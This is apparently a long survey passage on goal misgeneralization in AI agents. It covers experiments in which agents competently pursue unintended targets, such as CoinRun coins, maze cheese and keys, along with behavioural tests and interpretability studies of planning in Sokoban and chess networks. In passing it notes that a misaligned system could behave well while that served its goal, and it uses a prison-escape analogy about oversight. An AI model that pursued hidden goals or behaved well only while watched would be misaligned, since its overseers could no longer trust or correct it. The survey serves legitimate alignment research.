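Transformers can solve parity problems longer than those they were trained on if they write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) in a suitable format. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained models on parity problems of up to 30 symbols. Models using a standard format failed on longer strings, but models using a format that recorded each change from even to odd or back still did well at 60 symbols.

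In this format, the model alternates between symbols for "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more symbol than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last symbol is the answer. At each step the model only has to compare two counts and check which symbol it wrote last. A C-RASP program can do this, but no C-RASP program can give the answer in a single step.

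On harder tasks, such as tracking five objects through a series of reorderings, models did better when each position in the input had a unique label that they could repeat in their steps. Models with these labels could handle problems about 1.7 times as long as those in training, and recording changes as well improved results further.

Kraus and colleagues also proved a limit on what formatting can achieve. With a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, a chain of thought that fits the C-RASP theory can't solve problems outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Transformers without a chain of thought are already limited to these problems. If the number of labels can grow with the input, the idealized learner can extend any computation to longer inputs. But real models have finite vocabularies, and the result doesn't show that ordinary training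 would reliably find such a solution.

Another method makes parity easier to learn but does not extend it to unseen inputs. Abbe and colleagues trained a network to compute the product of 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, by starting with strings that had few −1s and gradually allowing more. Without this ordering, the same network failed to learn the product from as many as 100,000 examples. By the end of the ordered training, the examples could contain any number of −1s, so training left out no region of the input space.

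### Collapse, shortcut rules and goals

When accuracy falls towards chance, as it can on long strings, the score alone isn't enough to establish a capability failure. That is the usual explanation, but a network following the rule that subtracts 2 for every −1 would get about the same score. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check whether a simple rule predicts the errors in individual answers.

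Consistent errors alone are not evidence that a transformer has a misaligned goal. The network that computes x₂·x₃ makes consistent errors, which can look like competence directed at the wrong goal. But a random features model makes the same errors without having a goal, since it only computes a weighted sum of fixed random features.

Langosco and colleagues observed that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. For example, one could describe the x₂·x₃ network as unable to multiply the three inputs, or as competently multiplying two when it should multiply three. Both descriptions fit the same function, so testing more of the network's answers could not show which is right.

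Shah and colleagues' provisional test is whether a little tuning would make a model do the intended task, but this doesn't settle the matter. A few examples with x₁ = −1 might correct the network, but they would also supply the information missing from its training, so the correction wouldn't show that the network had the ability all along. Under either description, the practical remedy is to include training examples in which x₁ varies.

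An agent that acts over many steps provides more evidence than a classifier, which produces only an answer. If the agent avoids obstacles on its way to the wrong place, it can clearly still navigate.

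## Agents that stay competent but reach the wrong outcome

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. They used arcade-style games that generate a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. In most of the games, the reward coincided with another feature, such as a place or a colour, throughout training. The researchers then separated the two to see which one the agent followed.

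### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the agent then played levels with the coin in random places, it still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

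An agent often runs into a coin on its way elsewhere, so the number of coins it collects is a poor measure of whether it is heading for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude rule that randomly moved or jumped to the right. The researchers think the difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

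Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and a larger share reduced the misses further. The original 100,000 levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the end.

In the maze experiments, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it afterward, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner.

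In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was no longer a clue. It then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, since "reach the yellow thing" fits the training rewards equally well.

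In the last game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. This behavior looks more like an attraction to anything key-shaped than a plan to gather keys.

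### The permeable wall

"Move right" and "move to the wall" describe the same behaviour in an ordinary CoinRun level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues used their network's two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had also learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

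The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. An agent heading for the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back after passing through.

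The critic is the most obvious candidate for a represented objective in this network because it scores how good a situation is. Treating it as the agent's objective would have given the wrong prediction in all 114 cases. The actor doesn't use the critic's score to choose actions, so the score reflects what training rewarded rather than a criterion the agent applies. This network is a trained example of the problem that Filan illustrated with an invented maze program whose variable names were misleading.

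The test favours "move right" over one rival description. It doesn't show that the agent represents "right" as a goal, since a fixed tendency to press the right-hand key and jump over obstacles would also take it through the wall.

### Agents and devices

"Appears to pursue a goal" is vague, so Langosco and colleagues adopted a formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two descriptions of a system. A *device* description lists what the system does in response to each input. An *agent* description specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it.

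For a falling stone, the device description is better, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without the program's tree search, and Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive. A device description of the network would be a huge list of weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. So the agent description can be better even for a system that doesn't look ahead.

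The test starts from equal odds and applies Bayes' rule to the path that a system takes:

P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

Here p_agent is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and p_device is its probability averaged over many possible devices. If the path has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent description and 1 in 9,000 under the device description, the result is 0.9. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent description fits its paths better, on average, than the device description.

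They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. The middle columns below give the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better explanations.

| Path | Agent description | Device description | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
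| Random steps from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the two failures as intended, but the researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from a trained network. The misgeneralizing path is the shortest route to the old goal. The capability-failure path takes random steps but follows a memorized route if it crosses one. The figures therefore show that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but they don't measure anything about the CoinRun agents. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

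The devices in this comparison were also very limited. They could react only to the type of square directly in front of them, so they couldn't detect when to turn towards a distant corner. A table with one arrow for each square of the grid would give the shortest route to the old goal from any starting point, without comparing routes. Its paths would match the scripted ones, so it would also score 0.9999 on the test.

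This limitation applies to any test that uses only trajectories. Orseau and colleagues present the result as a subjective probability, which depends on the goals and devices the observer considers. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers, and that a learned optimizer need not misgeneralize.

### What counts as keeping an ability

Shah and colleagues' definition, unlike the earlier one, requires that the model could do the *intended* task in the new setting after a little tuning. An agent that runs and jumps well but can no longer recognize a coin would misgeneralize its goal under the earlier definition, but would count as a capability failure under theirs unless a little tuning restored that ability.

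An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues comes close to applying this requirement to CoinRun. They used their company's own algorithm to generate two guesses about what the reward had been for, and a person picked the one about the coin. After another 100,000 steps of training towards that guess, compared with 200 million in the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The agent learned what to aim for from the extra training, but that training was too short to have taught it to get through the levels, so it must already have had most of the necessary skill.

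In some of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent only partly pursues the wrong goal. In one game, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it, and shields destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. Later in these longer games, the monsters were often gone and shields were useless, but the agent kept collecting them at the expense of apples. It collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the fully wrong one. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200.

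Another example involves Gopher, a language model, without reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before computing an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was and then gave the right answer. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. Their definition allows this, but the model would behave the same way if it were copying the pattern of a question followed by an answer, and that explanation gives no reason to infer a planner.

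In another case, the agent's success changed its environment. It earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While it was still bad at chopping, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop more slowly.

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

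### The red-seeking lander

Barnett's agent made of if-then rules has a simple version that pursues the wrong target with no search at all. It lands a spacecraft on the moon. The real sign of a landing pad is a pair of flags, but every pad in training is also painted red, and the agent learns rules like these:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
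| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pads are blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater. It doesn't evaluate other landing sites or compare the results of different thruster settings.

The lander located the red ground correctly, so better information about the ground's position wouldn't correct its behavior. Barnett notes that it is only a way of speaking to call the lander mistaken about where the pad is. One could equally say that its goal differs from ours.

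Barnett proposed a similar account of the game with keys and chests before anyone ran the experiment. An agent could follow the wall until it saw a key, then go to the key. A simple feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once without feeding results back, could apply this rule, and Langosco and colleagues did use feedforward networks. That makes a fixed rule plausible, but it doesn't rule out search, since the transformers that search graphs also do so in a single pass.

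*Decision trees* are trained models that consist of if-then rules. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one that learned to cross a grid with lava in it. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved that grid, but researchers could see from its rules, before testing it anywhere else, that it had not learned the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. They can't do this with an ordinary neural network.

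Barnett and Hubinger's dispute about switch statements, which select an action according to the situation, was partly about what inspection tools should look for. Barnett asked what objective a person maximizes when told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective that covers both cases, but the instruction itself describes the behavior better. He argued that a tool designed to find a search's objective would fail on an agent like this, especially if its rules were nested. Hubinger replied that an objective made of separate pieces is natural and fairly easy to interpret, because a switch statement is simple and most of the difficult computation happens in the optimization. He was more worried about agents whose objective and optimization keep changing each other, as seems to happen in humans.

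Hubinger's description fits an agent whose rules call powerful search procedures, because the switch determines what those procedures search for. The lander's rules set the thrusters directly, with no optimization for an objective to guide, so the description doesn't fit it.

Hubinger and Barnett also disagreed about whether dangerous competence requires search. Hubinger accepted that simple agents can misgeneralize without search, but he thought, with some uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization. A commenter supported him with an argument from evolution: if bundles of heuristics worked as well in complicated environments, humans might never have evolved to search over actions. Barnett answered that an agent can use search and still go wrong because of a different part. Suppose a vehicle has a fixed rule to drive to red ground and calls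 a route planner to get there. The planner makes the vehicle more capable, but its objective, a short route, is harmless, so inspecting the planner alone would not reveal the problem.

This is a good reply to the claim that a misaligned goal must be the objective of a search, but a weaker one to the claim that dangerous agents will contain search, because Barnett's more capable agent does. Another participant in the debate suggested that even a little search could matter. A prisoner who spends an hour a day working on an escape lives much like one who never thinks about it, but a prison has to guard against him almost as carefully as against one who plots all day.

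### Training that leaves the goal ambiguous

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the situation in these experiments. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training setting. The objectives diverge substantially if, in some other setting, every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other. They prove that if a training method might produce any of the agents that are optimal in training, it might produce one that optimizes the wrong objective elsewhere.

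The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and its main use is to make the assumptions clear. It shows what might happen but not how likely it is, because real training methods favour some optimal policies over others. It also doesn't establish whether an agent searches, since Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from each change in the environment to a policy, which a table could implement. Their definition of goal misgeneralization is stricter than earlier ones because the agent has to be *optimal* for the wrong objective, so a CoinRun agent that sometimes gets stuck wouldn't qualify.

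Training often includes a few levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare these levels can be before training goes wrong. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0 when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the levels, the mouse's average score is only 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average score can therefore produce this mouse.

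Their alternative is to minimize the largest *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An adversary selects levels where the regret is high. For the mouse that ignores the cheese, the adversary would select levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the loss would rise from 0.01 to 1. They prove that if an agent's largest regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its score in deployment will be within that amount of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that the agent can train on them, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

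In experiments with three grid games, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to the wrong outcome until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals, or about 1% in the easiest game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels. The most flexible of them worked in all three games with as few as 1 in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely got high scores by chance in that game, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score.

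These remedies change which examples the agent learns from. They would help whether the network searches or follows a fixed rule, so their success is not evidence for either.

### Coherent preferences

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether agents have a consistent way of choosing between objects they have never seen together. An agent that had learned only to press the right-hand key would have no such way. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve had one target, and the other 96 learned a second after the first.

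The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects drawn from a set of 24, some of which had a colour or shape that none of these agents had trained on. Each agent played 100 games with each of the 276 possible pairs, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

They call an agent's preferences coherent if a single score for each object predicts its choices between any two of them. The probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their scores:

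P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent chooses A over B about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that favoured A over B, B over C and C over A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects, because it gave them only one object to find at a time.

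Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after learning a second one that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in the yellow-gem maze had followed colour. The two studies used different networks and objects, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that it is hard to predict which of two ambiguous features an agent will learn to follow.

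A simple model accounted for much of this. It gives each colour and shape a value, adds them to score an object, and simulates how training changes those values. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The evidence comes from one type of network and one training method, with a single run for each agent.

Coherent preferences strengthen the case for describing these agents by goals. They rule out erratic behaviour and make it unlikely that an agent has a separate, unrelated response to each pair of objects. They also allow useful predictions, since 24 scores summarize an agent's choices in 276 situations. Describing these agents by goals therefore does more than restate their program, unlike describing a calculator as maximizing the probability of its own output.

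The recorded choices don't show how the agent makes them, because different mechanisms could produce the same choices. A pair of scales produces coherent preferences without any search, since if A outweighs B and B outweighs C, then A outweighs C. The network could work similarly, with each colour and shape adding a fixed amount of pull towards an object. The success of the additive model fits this explanation well. But the network might also represent both objects as possible targets, score them and pick the better one, which would be a small search.

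Preferences also don't fully determine an agent's goal, because more than one reward function can fit the same preferences, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Rewards of 2 for a cross and 1 for a ring lead to the same choices as rewards of 200 and 100, if the agent always takes the best option. Inferring a reward function also requires assuming some rule for how rewards add up over time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in new environments, even assuming the agent is guided by a model of the world. Scores for objects in small mazes may therefore be little help in predicting what the same agent would do if reaching a cross meant crossing lava.

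Psychologists go beyond recording choices to test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting from habit. Abel and Ho describe experiments that remove the reward from a previously rewarding outcome, for instance by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place gives evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there is acting from habit.

The agent that followed a bot to the wrong spheres was in a similar situation. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had information that following the bot now brought penalties, but it kept following. This looks like a habit, though a planner whose goal was to follow the bot would have done the same. The penalties wouldn't have made following the bot any less valuable to such a planner. To run the test properly, researchers would have to change the value of whatever the agent is pursuing, which requires knowing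 whether and where the network represents it. The opposite error is also possible, since a system with a misaligned goal could behave well whenever that served the goal. This is partly why Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with measurements of activations.

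## Looking inside agents for goals and plans

An agent that competently reaches the wrong place may be carrying out a plan or following a fixed rule, and its path often fits both explanations. Researchers who can read and edit the agent's activations can get better evidence. They might decode a target or a series of future moves, then edit that target or plan and find that the agent changes course as predicted. They might also find that the network compares several possible futures and that its choice depends on the comparison.

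Researchers usually decode information from a network with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict something from the network's activations, such as the agent's next move. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and check whether the agent's behavior changes. Only evidence that the network compares options would show search, because a fixed rule can also have a target.

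### A target that researchers can move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this mouse's training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region in one corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

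In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. A planner that chose routes by their length would have little reason to respond to straight-line distance, so the effect looks more like an attraction to cheese that is close by in the picture.

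About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each of which works roughly like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

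They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went towards the part of the maze corresponding to that activation, even though there was no cheese there. This only partly controlled the agent, because it was harder to steer it to places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. Other parts of the network therefore probably track the cheese too.

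Researchers can therefore both decode the agent's target and change it, which no one has shown for the CoinRun agent. But the red-seeking lander would pass the same tests without searching, because changing the number that records where the red ground is would make it land somewhere else.

The edit may also change what the agent perceives rather than what it pursues. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, often as if the network hadn't seen it. Adding the vector had no effect, though it might have made the agent seek cheese more if it encoded how much the agent valued cheese. The study also didn't establish how the network finds its way through a maze to the target, or whether it uses search to do so.

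### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of recurrent network called DRC that plays the game. The version they examined runs its layers three times before each move. Training rewards the network for progress and completed levels, but gives it no model of the game or search procedure.

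Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the agent's activations at individual squares. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave a square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from where. Both did much better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

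To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. They edited its activations to represent "no box will leave this square" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, a push in the direction that route requires. The agent then solved the level the long way in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 4% to 32% for edits based on untrained probes. Similar edits to the representation of the agent's own walking route succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for untrained probes.

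Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels and found that a probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Their results also show why decoding a plan isn't enough to establish that it controls the agent's moves. A probe for the agent's own steps was fairly accurate, but edits based on it changed the agent's move as intended only 7% of the time, compared with 49% for the box probe. When an edit counted as successful if it could produce at least one of three alternative moves without an obvious deadlock, the rates were 21% for the agent-step probe and 83% for the box probe.

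The network also seems to use extra steps to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made it wait for six steps at the start of a level, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Waiting also raised its success rate by 4.7%, mainly by preventing early mistakes that would have blocked the solution.

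A network can have a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't compare several plans and select the best. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time a level required didn't track the number of positions that the A* search algorithm would have to examine.

Four of the same researchers reached a different conclusion a year later in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, without a probe. Each of these channels stands for a direction, and a high activation at a square means a box there will go that way. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

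They also worked out how the weights build a plan:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes leave a box's square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

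In the last step, the network compares candidate futures. In a level with two equally good routes, it briefly represented both before one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

There is a good case for calling this a learned optimizer, though its objective is unusual. The activations roughly estimate how good each move is, with targets raising the estimate and obstacles lowering it. But longer routes don't score lower, even though the training reward penalizes every step. The agent usually takes shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes. The network's objective therefore differs from the reward, though harmlessly, and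 applies only to the boxes and targets on the current board.

When a probe fails to find a value, the network may still be searching in a form the probe wasn't designed to detect. In the 2024 study, researchers looked for one value per plan, while the network apparently compares strengths on individual squares. The evidence against search in the modular addition network is stronger because researchers could account for nearly everything that network computed.

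Understanding the algorithm also helped the researchers extend it to new inputs. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search, so it chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each puzzle involves a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

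A probe could predict the destination of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy from a trained network's activations at the start of a puzzle. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a network with random weights.

The researchers then tested whether this information mattered. They replaced the activations on one square with activations from a slightly altered position. In one of the later layers, doing this on the follow-up move's destination reduced the odds of the correct *first* move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. They repeated the test on the other squares, except the altered one and the first move's destination. Replacing the activations on even the most sensitive of these squares would typically have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

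A more precise edit involved attention, which a transformer uses to move information between positions (here, squares). One number determined how much information passed from the follow-up move's destination back to the first move's destination. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this number to zero was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. This had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same part of the network to zero.

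This is good evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult positions like those the researchers selected. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, so it isn't evidence of search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in the same network. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one promising line often made the network choose another. A network that compares lines would do this, but so would one in which separate heuristics each support a different first move. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low.

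The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it ranked the correct move first at an earlier layer but not at the end. The signs of look-ahead were only somewhat weaker in these puzzles than in those the network solved. Most of the correct moves began sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves.

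When the researchers edited a late layer to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They concluded that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solution. The training objective would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

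The network probably calculated correctly, but a habit that works well in ordinary games outweighed the calculation. Someone who saw only the moves might instead conclude that the network couldn't look far enough ahead, or that it put safety above winning. So even if researchers find a planning process inside a network, they still have to show how much of its behaviour that process controls.

### A chess transformer on unusual boards

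*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a chess transformer that plays strongly without an external tree search. It learned from positions that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, had evaluated by searching, so training stored the results of many searches in its weights.

"Without search" means that no separate search algorithm runs around the network, which could still search internally. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Strong play alone can't show whether it has, so unusual positions are a natural test.

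A small version of the transformer, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in ordinary fast games. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, it was rated only 1539 against other programs. Ratings from different kinds of game aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own 270-million-parameter version. They first removed the few training positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as boards with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that type and on others that it couldn't have seen:

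| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

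The network almost always followed the rules, which nobody had programmed into it, and it did nearly as well on the unusual puzzles as on ordinary ones. On the boards crowded with knights, most of its moves were still legal, but they were rarely among Stockfish's top ten. That low match rate exaggerates the decline somewhat, since White has so many pieces that other moves may also win. The Chess960 figures make the network look better than it is, because a starting position has only about 20 legal moves and a random one would often be in the top ten.

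The decline looks like a capability failure, as nothing suggests that the network was skilfully pursuing a different outcome. But it doesn't show that the network lacks search. A collection of heuristics would struggle on a board with 15 knights, and so would a search that misjudged how good such positions were.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

The strongest objection to looking for goals inside networks is that even a successful edit doesn't identify a single goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its goal then depends partly on which yellow things its environment contains, so inspecting the mouse alone can't determine that goal. The same problem applies to the maze agent, whose cheese-tracking channels might also track other yellow objects. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems,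 or different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another.

Their own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to another classifier, which failed to identify the task each network had learned. But that classifier needed a code shared by many separately trained networks, whereas the Sokoban probes needed only one that was consistent within a single network. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing a goal.

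Arghal and colleagues make the best case for looking inside anyway, which is that a confused agent can seem aimless if we look only at its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to navigate grids presented as text. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Probes of its activations recovered a rough map of the grid, which placed the goal on average less than two squares from its true position. If this map were accurate, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct. Many of its errors may therefore have come from a poor picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

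That figure needs some caution because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid better overall than they fitted the decoded map. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurry map to one exact position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the map fitted more of the moves than the true grid did, but a looser criterion makes a match easier.

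Some of the agent's mistakes did follow a pattern. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The behaviour resembles the attraction to keys in Langosco and colleagues' game.

The two sides partly agree. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They mainly object to the idea that such a measure reveals an objective property of the system. They are probably right that no experiment will show that only one description of a goal is correct. But researchers can still answer narrower questions definitively. For example, cutting certain connections in the Sokoban network leaves two routes active, however researchers describe its goal.

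The evidence from the language model doesn't yet meet that standard. After the model had reasoned about the problem, a probe could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, but got the next five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This had an effect only when they changed every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Editing single layers at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. The model may therefore contain the map without using it in that form, much as the Sokoban agent's next steps were easier to decode than to change.

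## Language models: arithmetic, broad misbehaviour and incident replays

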